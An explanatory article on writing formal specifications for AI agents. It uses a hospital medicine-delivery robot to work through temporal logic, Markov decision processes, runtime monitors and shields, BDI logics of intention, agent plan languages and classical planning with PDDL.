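# How formal specifications can express what an AI agent is meant to do

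## What a formal specification of an agent consists of

A formal specification states which behaviours of a system are acceptable, in a language with exact rules of grammar and meaning. Engineers have long written formal specifications for hardware and software, and now also write them for AI agents, which are programs and robots that repeatedly observe their surroundings and choose an action. A computer can check a robot's run against a formal specification and return a definite answer, or search a design for ways the robot could go wrong. If the instruction is in English, someone first has to decide what it means.

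In *Formal Specification*, van Lamsweerde distinguishes being formal from being precise. A formal language has rules for which strings of symbols count as sentences (its syntax), what each sentence means (its semantics) and how to derive further facts from sentences (its proof theory). A hospital protocol may be very precise without having such rules.

Formal specification grew out of attempts to prove programs correct. Van Lamsweerde traces it to the late 1940s, when Alan Turing observed that a program is easier to reason about when it is annotated with facts that should hold at particular points. In the late 1960s, Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Peter Naur proposed techniques for proving that a program agrees with such annotations. These techniques suited programs that take an input, compute and stop, because one can specify such programs by stating what the output should be for each input.

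An operating system has no final output, and the computer scientist Amir Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, complained that the classical approach ignored such programs, "for which halting is rather an abnormal situation". An operating system's specification must describe behavior over time, for example that whenever a request arrives, the system eventually grants it. To express such requirements, Pnueli borrowed a fragment of tense logic, a branch of logic for statements whose truth changes with time. Its two basic operators are F, "it will be that", and G, "henceforth always", so the example becomes G (request → F grant). Pnueli defined a system as some states, a relation that links each state to its possible successors, and an initial state. This was general enough to cover programs that drive robots, and a robot that works around the clock is much closer to an operating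 system than to a program that sorts a list, though all the paper's examples concern ordinary software.

### The robot, its states and its traces

Take a robot that works on one floor of a hospital. It collects medicine at the pharmacy, delivers it to the ward and recharges at a dock. An ordinary hallway connects these places. So does a surgical corridor, which the robot must never enter. Four letters stand for four facts:

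- p: the robot is at the pharmacy
- w: the robot is at the ward
- c: the robot is in the surgical corridor
- d: the robot is at the dock

Each of these is an atomic proposition, a yes-or-no fact that has no smaller parts and can be combined with others into longer statements. For simplicity, we assume that staff load the medicine whenever the robot arrives at the pharmacy and unload it at the ward, so a visit to p and then to w counts as a delivery.

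A state describes everything the model includes about the situation at one moment, which here means the robot's location, its battery charge and whether it has medicine aboard. An action is something the robot can do in a state, such as driving to the next location, waiting or charging. A policy is the rule that picks the action. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) uses the most general form, in which a policy takes the whole history of states and actions so far and returns a probability for each action now available. Many policies need only the current state, but whether that is enough depends on what the state contains. If the state were just the location, a robot in the hallway would have to remember where it had been to choose between turning towards the pharmacy and turning towards the ward. It doesn't need that memory if the state also includes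 whether it has medicine aboard.

The labelling function connects states to atomic propositions. For each state it returns the set of propositions that hold there. In symbols it is L: S → 2^AP, where S is the set of states, AP the set of atomic propositions and 2^AP the collection of all subsets of AP. Applied to each state of a run in turn, it produces the trace. If the robot goes from the dock through the hallway to the pharmacy, back through the hallway to the ward, and home again, the trace is

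{d}, ∅, {p}, ∅, {w}, ∅, {d}, …

where ∅, the empty set, marks moments in the hallway, when none of the four facts holds. The battery charge has dropped out. As Katoen (2019), in *Safety and Liveness Properties*, puts it in a lecture on the subject, the states themselves are not observable, only their atomic propositions.

The theory usually takes traces to be infinite, even for a machine that someone will eventually switch off. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) turns a run that ends into an infinite trace by repeating its final state forever. If a robot parks at the dock for good, for example, its trace continues with {d} after {d}. Any trace that someone actually records is finite, which matters when people check robots while they run.

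### Acceptable traces, and a formula that picks them out

A specification defines a set of acceptable traces. A run satisfies the specification if its trace is in the set, and a system satisfies it if every trace the system can produce is in the set. Alpern and Schneider gave this definition for sequences of program states, and Katoen gives it for traces.

A system meets a requirement only if every possible trace satisfies it, so a single violating trace is enough for failure, even if that trace is unlikely. Katoen gives the example of two program threads that share a resource through a semaphore, a kind of lock. The requirement that the two never use the resource at once holds, because no possible trace breaks it. The requirement that a waiting thread eventually gets its turn fails, because in one trace thread 1 enters again and again while thread 2 waits forever.

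The text of a specification is different from the set of traces it denotes. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues) calls the set a property and uses "specification" only for the text, though it acknowledges that most work in the area doesn't separate the two. Two formulas that look nothing alike can express the same requirement if they denote the same set of traces.

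Here is a specification for the robot:

F w ∧ G ¬c

In words, the formula is "eventually the robot is at the ward, and always the robot is not in the surgical corridor". *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula with the same structure for the instruction "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2".

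The syntax settles that this string is a formula at all. An atomic proposition is a formula. Putting ¬ ("not"), F or G in front of a formula gives a formula, and so does joining two formulas with ∧ ("and"). By these rules "w ∧ G" is not a formula, because nothing follows the G. The semantics then fixes, piece by piece, which traces the formula accepts:

- F w accepts a trace if at least one set in it contains w.
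- G ¬c accepts a trace if no set in it contains c.
- The ∧ accepts exactly the traces that both halves accept.

The trace above has w in its fifth set and c in none, so it passes as long as the robot stays out of the corridor from then on, and checking this requires no judgement.

It is also a poor specification, because a robot that drives straight from the dock to the ward with nothing aboard satisfies it. A better one is F (p ∧ F w) ∧ G ¬c, which requires the robot to be at the pharmacy at some point and at the ward then or later. A specification can also be too strict, as with F w ∧ G ¬w, which no robot could satisfy because no trace does. Wing, in *A Specifier's Introduction to Formal Methods*, calls a specification consistent if at least one thing satisfies it, and unambiguous if it determines exactly one set of things that satisfy it.

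### What "take the medicine to the ward safely" leaves open

The English sentence fails that second test because three people could interpret "take the medicine to the ward safely" as three different sets of traces. The table compares their readings on four runs. All but the last run end with the robot parked at the dock.

| Run | Reach the ward, avoid the corridor | Pharmacy first, then the ward, avoid the corridor | The same, and return to the dock afterwards |
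|---|---|---|---|
| Dock, hallway, pharmacy, hallway, ward, hallway, dock | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| Dock, hallway, ward, hallway, dock | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Dock, hallway, pharmacy, corridor, ward, hallway, dock | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| Dock, hallway, pharmacy, hallway, ward, hallway, then a flat battery in the hallway | accepted | accepted | rejected |

A nurse would reject the second run, since "take the medicine" involves having some. The last run is harder to judge because the medicine arrived, but the sentence doesn't specify whether a dead robot blocking a hallway counts as "safely". It also doesn't specify whether one delivery is enough or the robot should keep delivering all day, or how late is too late. If a cleaner has closed the hallway and the corridor is the only way through, it is also unclear whether the robot should wait, perhaps for hours,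 or take the corridor.

Wing holds that a specification language based on a natural language is not formal, because natural languages are inherently ambiguous. She also thinks that the greatest benefit often comes more from the process of formalising than from the resulting document. The table is a small example, since nobody had to ask about the flat battery until someone tried to write the formula.

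Some readings cannot be expressed by any formula over p, w, c and d. If the robot knocks a patient over in the hallway, the trace is the same as for a careful run, so every formula over these four letters is either true of both runs or false of both. To forbid collisions, the specifier has to add an atomic proposition, say h for "the robot is touching a person", and the robot needs a sensor that can detect contact. Bartocci and colleagues therefore treat the choice of what to observe as part of specifying. The specifier also has to explain in plain words what h means, including whether brushing someone's sleeve counts as touching. Van Lamsweerde argues that such explanations have to be informal, because a formal one would introduce further terms that also need explaining.

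### Markov decision processes, with and without a reward

In a real hallway, the same action can have different results. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state (or a probability for each possible one), a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the transitions with a delivery drone on a grid of city blocks. When the drone steers north, a south-west wind sometimes pushes it into the cell to the north-east, which in one spot is a building.

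The reward function assigns a number to each step. The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is the expected sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ for the next, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 for a delivery four steps from now adds about 6.6. The best policy is the one with the highest value.

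Now take the reward and the discount factor away and put the atomic propositions and the labelling function in their place. The result is a labelled Markov decision process. The world behaves just as before, but the model no longer contains any statement of what the agent is for, and a formula has to supply it. (Usage varies. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) counts the labels as part of a plain Markov decision process and adds the reward separately, whereas *SpecRLBench* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks for learning agents, starts from the reward and adds the labels.)

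When outcomes are random, a single policy can produce many traces, some acceptable and some not, so we measure the probability that its trace is acceptable. *SpecRLBench* defines the best policy as the one that maximizes this probability. Suppose the robot is in the hallway with medicine aboard, and each attempt to drive on takes it to the ward with probability 0.90, leaves it stuck in the hallway behind a trolley with probability 0.08, and sends it through the wrong door into the surgical corridor with probability 0.02. The robot keeps trying until it leaves the hallway, and if it reaches the ward it stays there. Let x be the probability that it satisfies F w ∧ G ¬c, meaning that it reaches the ward and never enters the corridor. It can reach the ward on this attempt, or get stuck and face the same odds again, so x = 0.90 + 0.08x, which gives x ≈ 0.978. A robot that never leaves the hallway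 is certain to satisfy G ¬c, but it has zero probability of satisfying the whole formula because it never reaches the ward.

### Specifying, verifying and enforcing

Writing the formula, checking whether a robot will obey it, and stepping in when the robot is about to break it are three separate jobs. People often call all three "formal methods", but it's possible to do one well and another badly. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) make the same division for agents built on language models, and regard each part as difficult in its own right.

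Specifying is what the robot example has done so far: saying what is wanted.

Verifying checks a design against the specification, ideally before anyone switches the robot on. In model checking, the main automatic method, a program takes a model of the system and a formula and examines every run the model allows. This can take a lot of computation because the number of states is often huge. The result also applies only to the model, and the actual machine may behave slightly differently. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) describes a lighter check that works on the real system as it runs. A monitor reads the trace so far and outputs true, false or inconclusive. It should output true only if every possible continuation satisfies the formula, and false only if none does. For F w, the monitor switches to true when the robot arrives at the ward. For F w ∧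 G ¬c, it can never output true, because the robot could still enter the corridor later. It outputs inconclusive until c appears, and then switches to false.

A monitor of this kind only detects a violation, and by then the robot is in the surgical corridor. Enforcing a specification means changing what happens during the run, and designs differ in where they intervene. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) describes an enforcer that edits a stream of events by suppressing, delaying or inserting them. It must pass on any compliant event unchanged, and it cannot take back what it has already let through. Könighofer and colleagues use a shield, which either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. The shield has to look ahead. In the drone example, it keeps the drone out of a certain open cell because from there the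 wind can push the drone into a building whether it steers north or east.

Könighofer and colleagues keep the safety specification separate from whatever the agent is learning to do. A shield for G ¬c will keep the hospital robot out of the surgical corridor, but it will not make the robot deliver medicine, and it will not correct a robot that sits at the dock all day. The guarantee also holds only for the model used to compute the shield. If the floor plan in that model shows a storeroom where the surgical corridor actually is, the shield will let the robot drive in.

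## Objectives and plans as two kinds of intent

An objective states what should be true of the outcome or the course of events and leaves the actions open. For example, the formula F w ∧ G ¬c requires the hospital robot to reach the ward and stay out of the surgical corridor, but lets it choose every turn, wait and recharge along the way. A plan states which actions to take, in what order and under what conditions. People often give instructions in this form, such as "go to the pharmacy, wait for the medicine, then drive down the hallway to the ward."

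Agent programmers call objectives declarative and plans procedural. *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, 2011) sorts goals by whether they concern states of the world or actions. One logic can express both. If done(a) means that the agent has performed action a, then "perform a at some point" is F done(a), which has the same form as F w. The two are also hard to separate in practice. The formula F (p ∧ F w) mentions only places, but it reads almost like a route that goes to the pharmacy and then the ward.

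Let m stand for "the medicine is at the ward". Many plans achieve the objective F m. The robot can drive straight to the pharmacy or charge first, and it can carry the medicine through the hallway or the surgical corridor.

Conversely, the same trace can fit several intents. A visitor sees the robot drive from the dock to the pharmacy, on to the ward and home again. The robot's objective may be to get medicine to the ward or to visit every room once a morning, or it may just be working through a fixed list of moves. The visitor can only tell these apart on a day when something changes. If a nurse has already carried the medicine over, a robot with the objective F m has nothing left to do, while a robot with a list of moves drives to the pharmacy anyway.

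Suppose a cleaner closes the hallway. The plan fails unless its author included a step for closed hallways. A robot with the objective F m can look for another route if it can predict where its actions will take it, but the route it finds is the surgical corridor. The plan's author never had to mention the corridor, because the plan specified the hallway. The objective's author has to add G ¬c, and a further prohibition for every other unwanted method. A plan therefore suits a place where its author can foresee the circumstances, while an objective suits one where its author can at least foresee what would be unacceptable.

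Objectives also leave engineers some freedom. Singh, in *Semantical Considerations on Some Primitives for Agent Specification*, gives the example of a cash machine with several ways of paying out. He thinks a specification shouldn't list them, because choosing among them is the implementer's job.

### Goals to reach and goals to keep

An achievement goal has the form F φ, meaning that φ should become true at some point. A maintenance goal has the form G φ, meaning that φ should stay true. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, calls these transient and invariant goals, respectively, and argues that an agent needs both. A self-driving car with only invariant goals could satisfy them by staying parked, and one with only the goal of reaching a destination could satisfy it without avoiding collisions.

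Maintenance goals can be reactive or proactive. Suppose a robot should keep its battery above 20%. A reactive robot heads for the dock once the charge has dropped to 19%, whereas a proactive robot turns down a delivery that would drain the battery that far. The reactive robot violates G φ each time it lets the charge drop that low. It satisfies only the weaker condition that whenever the charge is too low, the robot eventually restores it.

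Many everyday tasks fit neither form. Dastani and colleagues consider a software assistant that books meetings. As an achievement goal, the task is over as soon as the meeting is in everyone's calendar, and the assistant may ignore a key participant who drops out the next day. They therefore combine the two forms:

F (scheduled ∧ (available U occurred))

Here φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", means that ψ becomes true at some point and φ holds at every moment before that. The assistant must schedule the meeting and then keep the participants available until it takes place. A second example, (¬bookTravel) U budgetApproved, forbids booking travel before the budget is approved. It also requires the approval to come eventually, so the assistant violates the formula if management never approves the budget, even if it never books travel.

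Dastani and colleagues run such goals by translating them into simple achieve and maintain goals, which existing agent platforms support. In their correctness argument, they assume that an adopted achieve goal eventually succeeds and that a maintain goal never fails while it is in force. These assumptions are hard to reconcile with the case of the participant who drops out.

### Intentions as commitments

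The best-known formal work on intent starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people act. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, he argued that beliefs and desires are not enough to explain human action, and that intentions are a separate state of mind. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, summarize the theory with an example. In autumn, someone wants to go to Paris in spring. The desire only inclines them to go. Once they intend to go, they are committed and start working out the details: which weekend, train or plane, the 7am or 9am train, and metro or taxi to the station.

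On this account, intentions save effort. People don't have time to recompute the best course of action at every moment, so they settle some questions and don't reopen them. An intention also removes options from consideration. Someone who has decided to drive to Amsterdam no longer has a reason to study the train timetable. People give up an intention only when they have achieved it, believe it is impossible, or have abandoned a further intention that it served.

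Bratman treats plans as intentions, usually incomplete ones with smaller plans nested inside them. "Take the train" is a step in a plan to visit Paris, but it is also an objective that leaves open how to get to the station.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people commit in this way. In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng et al. (2023) had participants navigate a two-dimensional game with two equally desirable destinations and compared them with an agent driven purely by desires. Across four experiments, they found three signs of commitment in the humans but not the agent, including persistent pursuit of a goal.

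### Logics of intention

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, turned the theory into a logic by stating exactly when an agent may drop a goal, and they offered the result as a specification for artificial agents. In the slightly simplified version that Meyer and colleagues give, Bel φ means that the agent believes φ, and Pref φ means that it prefers φ to be true. Three definitions build on each other:

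- The agent has an achievement goal φ if Pref F φ ∧ Bel ¬φ. It prefers that φ come true and believes that φ is false now.
- It has a persistent goal φ if it has the achievement goal φ and keeps it until Bel φ ∨ Bel G ¬φ, that is, until it believes φ is true or believes φ never will be.
- It intends φ if it has the persistent goal φ and believes that an action of its own will eventually bring φ about.

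Let φ be m, the proposition that the medicine is at the ward. A robot that expects a nurse to carry the medicine there can have m as a persistent goal, but it doesn't intend m, because it doesn't expect to bring m about itself.

The definitions also exclude side effects from what an agent intends. Someone who intends to go to the dentist and believes that it will hurt does not therefore intend to be in pain. Cohen and Levesque define intention entirely in terms of belief, preference, time and action, although Bratman had argued that intention cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires.

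Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff kept belief, desire and intention as three separate basic operators, which gave BDI logic its name. Time branches in their logic, so each moment has many possible futures, and a formula can require something to hold in all of them or in at least one. They used this logic to describe agents that differ in how readily they give up an intention. The table applies their definitions to a robot that intends to deliver medicine.

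| Type of commitment | When the agent may drop the intention | The hallway closes for good and the robot knows of no other way | The doctor cancels the order, so delivery is no longer a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | Keeps trying | Keeps trying |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible | May stop | Keeps trying |
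| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or success is no longer a goal | May stop, since goals must be believed possible | May stop |

Branching time also helps with the puzzle of Little Nell, a girl in mortal danger. Her rescuer intends to save her and believes the rescue will succeed, and therefore concludes that she will be safe and that the intention can be dropped. This reasoning is hard to block if the logic has only one future and Nell is safe in it. With branching futures, the rescuer believes only that Nell is safe in some of them, which is not a reason to drop the intention.

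Explaining when an intention leads to success is harder. Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded, but the proof assumes that every intention is eventually dropped. Since a blind agent may drop its intention only when it believes it has succeeded, the conclusion follows almost immediately, even for a robot in front of a permanently closed hallway. Singh objects that theories of this kind effectively assume success. In his own theorem, an agent succeeds if it intends the result, sticks to the intention long enough, knows how to achieve it and acts on that knowledge. Knowing how requires more than being able to perform the right action. Someone who can dial every combination on a safe can dial the right one, but they don't know how to open the safe unless they know which one it is.

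### Languages for partial plans

Rao also designed AgentSpeak, a programming language for BDI agents. As Léveillé (2025), in *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)*, explains, an AgentSpeak plan has three parts: the goal it serves, the conditions (usually beliefs) under which the agent may use it, and a sequence of actions. For the hospital robot, a plan could look like this:

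```
+!medicine_delivered :
    order_received & hallway_open
  <- !at_pharmacy; wait_for_loading; !at_ward; wait_for_unloading.
```

An exclamation mark means a goal, so two of the four steps are themselves objectives, and the agent needs further plans for them.

Singh, Rao and Georgeff give an example of a failed plan in *Formal Methods in DAI* (distributed artificial intelligence). John is thirsty and has two plans, drinking soda and drinking tap water. He picks soda, opens the refrigerator and finds none. The system drops that intention but keeps the goal of quenching his thirst, so it selects the other plan and John drinks from the tap. This gets some of the benefit of both kinds of intent, since the agent keeps its goal when a plan fails and uses only plans that someone has written. But someone has to write every plan. Léveillé calls this tedious and highly error-prone, and built a tool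 that computes AgentSpeak plans from a goal formula instead. He tried it on a small game in which two agents, unsure of their starting positions, have to meet at a treasure and mine it together, and the generated plans worked.

Hierarchical task networks are another way to write down part of a plan. The author lists tasks and, for each task, one or more methods for breaking it into smaller tasks. A planner picks methods until only actions the robot can perform directly remain. "Deliver medicine" might split into collecting it and carrying it, with one method for carrying it down the hallway and another for handing it to a porter. The planner can choose either method, but it will never use the surgical corridor because no method contains it. Léveillé describes work by Sardiña and colleagues, who used such networks to let BDI agents look ahead, so that choices made for the current goal also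 prepare them for later ones.

Golog, a programming language for robots, allows gaps in an otherwise ordinary program. The author can write "do either this or that", and the interpreter searches for choices that let the program run to the end. Singh, Rao and Georgeff describe the same device in dynamic logic, a logic of programs. There a + b means doing a or b, whichever works, and φ? is a test that rules out any branch on which φ is false. The robot's program could be

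collect ; (hallway + porter) ; m?

which is a partial plan with an objective as its last step. They warn that such a program may be impossible to execute as it stands, because the agent may have to look arbitrarily far ahead to find out which branch works.

### Recording why each step is there

A program in any of these languages can contain a step without the reason for it. This becomes a problem when an engineer wants to delete the step years later. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed intent specifications to address this problem. Navarro, Lundqvist and Leveson, in *An Intent Specifications Model for a Robotic Software Control System*, apply them to Tessellator, a robot for waterproofing the Space Shuttle's roughly 17,000 heat-resistant tiles with a toxic chemical.

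An intent specification has seven levels: project management, the system's purpose, its design principles, its externally visible behaviour, the detailed design, the physical implementation and records from operation. Each level contains the reasons for the level below it, and links between levels run in both directions. Most of the text in the Tessellator example is plain English, and only the fourth level, the visible behaviour, uses a formal language that a computer can execute and analyse.

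One hazard on the list is that the robot's base becomes unstable, for instance if the arm is extended while the stabilizing legs are up. The engineers derive two constraints from this hazard: the arm must move only when the legs are deployed, and the legs must not retract until the arm is fully stowed. Each constraint links to the design principles that enforce it. Another entry records that the base must stop before the laser scanner takes a position reading, because the scanner's calculation assumes that the base is not moving. An engineer who later installs a scanner that works while the base is moving can see that the stop is no longer needed. Navarro and colleagues write that engineers without such records have sometimes left obsolete functions in a design for fear of breaking something, and that this has led to accidents.

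### Intended results and accidental ones

Leveson's "why" is the designers' intent. Singh wants the specification to include the agent's own intentions too, because plain temporal logic cannot express them. A robot that sets out for the ward and gets stuck behind a trolley violates F w (the robot is eventually in the ward), and so does a robot that never tried to get there. A robot that meant to go to the dock but took a wrong turn into the ward satisfies it. Singh also gives the example of a cash machine, which is usually required to pay out if the card is valid and the machine has enough money. This requirement doesn't distinguish between trying to pay and being able to, although a machine with jammed rollers may try and fail.

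He fixes this by adding, for every moment, the set of futures that the agent prefers. The agent intends whatever eventually happens in all of them. Suppose a household robot prefers two futures. The room gets warm in both, but there is a breeze in only one, so the robot intends the warmth and not the breeze. If the heating bill also goes up in both, the robot intends that too, although most people would call it a side effect. In logics of this type, an agent that intends something also counts as intending all its logical consequences, a related flaw that Singh, Rao and Georgeff acknowledge.

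For many requirements the distinction doesn't matter. A patient in surgery is in just as much danger if the robot enters the room by mistake. The distinction matters when the outcome is partly outside the agent's control. No robot can guarantee delivery in a building where anyone can close a hallway, but a designer can require it to keep trying. Singh gives the example of a rule that agents must intend to keep their promises, even if they can't be sure of success. The distinction also matters for prediction, because a robot that reached the ward by accident today will probably not be there tomorrow, and for assigning blame.

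### Fisher, Dennis and Webster: checking the choice

In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster build a verification method on this distinction. They check whether an agent chooses rightly given what it believes, and leave aside whether the choice works out. One reason is that nobody has a precise model of the real world, so nobody can prove what an action will do there. The other is that we judge people in much the same way. We say someone acted safely if they competently used all the information they had and made the safest decision they could, even if it went wrong.

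The method needs a system whose decisions are made in one identifiable place. In an unmanned aircraft, for example, an autopilot handles the flying, and a separate agent program decides where to go and what to do about faults. Fisher and colleagues write this program in Gwendolen, a descendant of AgentSpeak, so its beliefs, goals and intentions are explicit data. A model checker then runs the program on every possible combination of incoming perceptions. With B for "the agent believes" and I for "the agent intends", a typical requirement is

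B(φ ⇒ F bad) ⇒ G ¬I φ

If the agent believes that φ eventually leads to something bad, it never intends φ.

They tried the approach on three systems. The first was a robot searching for earthquake survivors. They proved that whenever it believes it can leave an area, it either believes it has found a person or believes the area is empty. It may still be wrong, because someone could be buried where the sensors don't reach. If the sensors are assumed to be accurate, the proof also shows that the robot has actually found the person or the area really is empty.

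The second was a satellite that has to stay on a path. They could not prove that it always does, since a broken fuel line can push it off, but they proved that it forms an intention to return once it believes it is off the path. Some of their attempted proofs failed and exposed bugs. In one, the satellite received an order to move to a new position while it was recovering from a fault, and it tried to go to two places at once.

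For an unmanned aircraft, they translated three of Britain's Rules of the Air into formulas. The rule that an aircraft may not taxi without permission became

G (B taxiing ⇒ B taxiClearanceGiven)

and the agent passed, as it did on the other two. Every fact in this formula is inside a B, though. An aircraft that wrongly believes it has clearance satisfies it, and so does one that is taxiing without believing that it is. Fisher and colleagues are open about this. They divide the question of correctness into whether the agent's choices are right given its beliefs and whether the beliefs are accurate, and they address only the first. The method also depends on being able to read the beliefs. They exclude systems that run on neural networks alone, because the reasons for their actions are often opaque.

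The requirement about bad outcomes is also too strict for an agent that has to weigh risks. If the agent believes that every available option ends badly, the requirement forbids it from intending any of them, even the least bad. Fisher and colleagues say the most important next step is to add probability. They would like to prove instead that the agent never picks an option it believes is more likely to end badly than the alternatives.

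## Why planning needs a model of how the world responds

Fisher and colleagues can leave aside whether an agent's choices succeed, because a programmer has already written the plans the agent chooses from. A robot that computes its own plan from the objective F m, "the medicine is eventually at the ward", has to predict the result of each action. It does this using a dynamics model, which describes how each action changes the state of the world.

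### A planning problem and its solution

The simplest version, classical planning, assumes that every action has exactly one outcome. A problem then consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a list of actions. It solves the problem if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end.

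Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson introduced this format in 1971 with STRIPS, a planner for the robot Shakey. Most planners now read PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues designed in 1998 so that different planners could compete on the same problems. People write PDDL by hand or have a language model draft it, which brings errors of its own. Here is one action for the hospital robot:

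```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?from) (connected ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (robot-at ?to) (not (robot-at ?from))))
```

The words with question marks are variables, so this one entry covers every drive from one place to another. The robot also needs the actions "load" and "unload". "Load" requires the robot and the medicine to be in the same place and puts the medicine aboard, and "unload" does the reverse.

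The robot starts at the dock and the medicine starts at the pharmacy. The goal is for the medicine to be at the ward. A basic PDDL goal describes only the final state, so it cannot express G ¬c, the ban on the surgical corridor. The simplest fix is to leave the corridor off the map, which makes the hallway the only route between the dock, the pharmacy and the ward.

A planner can search for a plan by working outwards from the initial state and ignoring any state it has already seen:

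1. At the dock, the robot can only drive into the hallway.
2. From the hallway, it can drive to the pharmacy or the ward.
3. At the ward, it has nothing to unload, so that branch ends. At the pharmacy, it can load the medicine.
4. With the medicine aboard, it can drive back into the hallway.
5. From there, it can drive to the ward or the dock, or unload in the hallway.
6. Unloading at the ward achieves the goal.

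The plan has six actions, and the problem has only 20 states (four positions for the robot times five for the medicine, including aboard). With 100 places and ten packages there would be about 10²² states, far too many to list. Planners therefore estimate how far each state is from the goal and explore the most promising ones first. A common way to estimate this distance is to assume that actions never make anything false. After the robot has visited the hallway, the pharmacy and the ward, it counts as being in all three at once, so it never has to drive back. The estimate for the initial state is therefore five actions instead of six.

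### What an action leaves unchanged

The drive action has two effects: the robot is at the new place and no longer at the old one. Its definition doesn't include the medicine, so it doesn't follow in ordinary logic that the medicine stays in the pharmacy while an empty robot drives down the hallway, though any reader would assume it does. "After driving, the robot is in the hallway" is consistent with the medicine having vanished.

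John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty, known as the frame problem, in 1969. The obvious remedy is to add a statement for each fact that each action leaves unchanged. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that could mean nearly 100,000 statements.

STRIPS doesn't need statements of what each action leaves unchanged, because it assumes that an action changes only the facts listed in its effects. PDDL has kept this convention. In 1991, Raymond Reiter avoided most of these statements in ordinary logic by writing one statement for each fact, giving the conditions under which it holds after an action. For example, the medicine is at a place after an action if and only if the action unloaded it there, or it was there already and the action didn't load it. Golog, the robot language with gaps for the interpreter to fill, uses statements of this type.

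Under this convention, anything an action's description leaves out is assumed to stay the same. Since the drive action doesn't mention the battery, driving uses no charge in this model, and a planner could schedule forty deliveries without a stop at the dock. Nothing in the model changes unless the robot acts, either. Sifakis distinguishes controllable actions, which the agent chooses, from uncontrollable ones, which come from its environment and which it can only anticipate. A cleaner closing the hallway is an uncontrollable action, which the model above cannot represent.

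### One goal, two right answers

Suppose the ward moves to the floor above, and the robot can get there by lift or ramp. The ramp works with probability 0.95. If the chosen route fails, the robot is stuck and the delivery is lost. The robot should take the ramp in a building where the lift works with probability 0.90, but the lift in a building where that probability is 0.98.

The goal F m and the available actions are the same in both buildings, so a rule that picks an action from the goal alone will be wrong in one of them. The robot only needs to know which probability is larger, not the exact values. A mistake matters little here, since a robot that takes the ramp in the second building still succeeds about 97% as often as it could.

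An agent needs a goal as well as a model. Sifakis points out that a model can predict what might happen but cannot by itself determine what the agent should do.

### Actions with several outcomes

A fixed list of actions is not enough when the robot cannot be sure what each action will do. It needs a plan that depends on what happens along the way. Planning researchers grade such plans by how much they guarantee:

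- A weak plan reaches the goal if the outcomes are favourable, but it can fail.
- A strong plan reaches the goal within a fixed number of steps, whatever the outcomes.
- A strong cyclic plan may repeat steps, but it never enters a state from which it can no longer reach the goal.

Suppose that the ramp is always clear and that the lift either arrives or shows an "out of order" sign. Then "call the lift, and take the ramp if the lift is out of order" is a strong plan. If the robot instead has to pass a trolley in a hallway, each attempt may leave the robot where it was. No strong plan exists, because the trolley could block any number of attempts, but "keep trying until you get through" is a strong cyclic plan. It works unless the trolley blocks the robot forever, which is what would happen if every attempt had the worst possible outcome.

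Whether a state is a dead end depends on the specification as well as the building. In the earlier Markov decision process, each attempt to reach the ward sent the robot into the surgical corridor with probability 0.02. If the specification is just F w, the robot can drive out and try again, so retrying is a strong cyclic plan. If it is F w ∧ G ¬c, entering the corridor violates the specification permanently, so retrying is only a weak plan, which succeeds with probability 0.978.

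Retrying also changes the choice between the lift and the ramp. If a failure delays the robot by only a few minutes and it can try again, both routes get the medicine to the ward with probability 1, so F m gives no reason to prefer either. A preference would have to come from something the formula leaves out, such as time.

### Acting without a model

A dynamics model is hard to build, and errors in it lead to errors in the robot's behavior. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that robots can do without one. He held that the world is its own best model, because a robot that keeps sensing its surroundings can respond to what is there instead of predicting it. For example, a robot that turns away whenever it detects an obstacle doesn't need a floor plan or a model of how trolleys move.

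Model-free learning also avoids predicting which state an action leads to. The agent tries actions, keeps track of how well each one turns out in each situation, and comes to favour those that do well. After enough deliveries, the hospital robot would favour the better of the lift and the ramp.

Other robots learn by imitation. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a single policy that learned 100 simulated household tasks from demonstrations. If the robot drops a beetroot, it picks the beetroot up and continues. But the policy scored only 0.10 at installing smoke detectors, while a language-model agent that could practise scored 1.0 on the same task.

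It is hard to say whether a policy like this works without a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model" surprisingly ambiguous and notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one.

### Richens et al.: recovering a model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define a world model as an estimate of every transition probability, with a limit on the error. They prove that anyone who can question a sufficiently capable agent can compute such a model from its choices, without looking inside it or knowing anything about its training.

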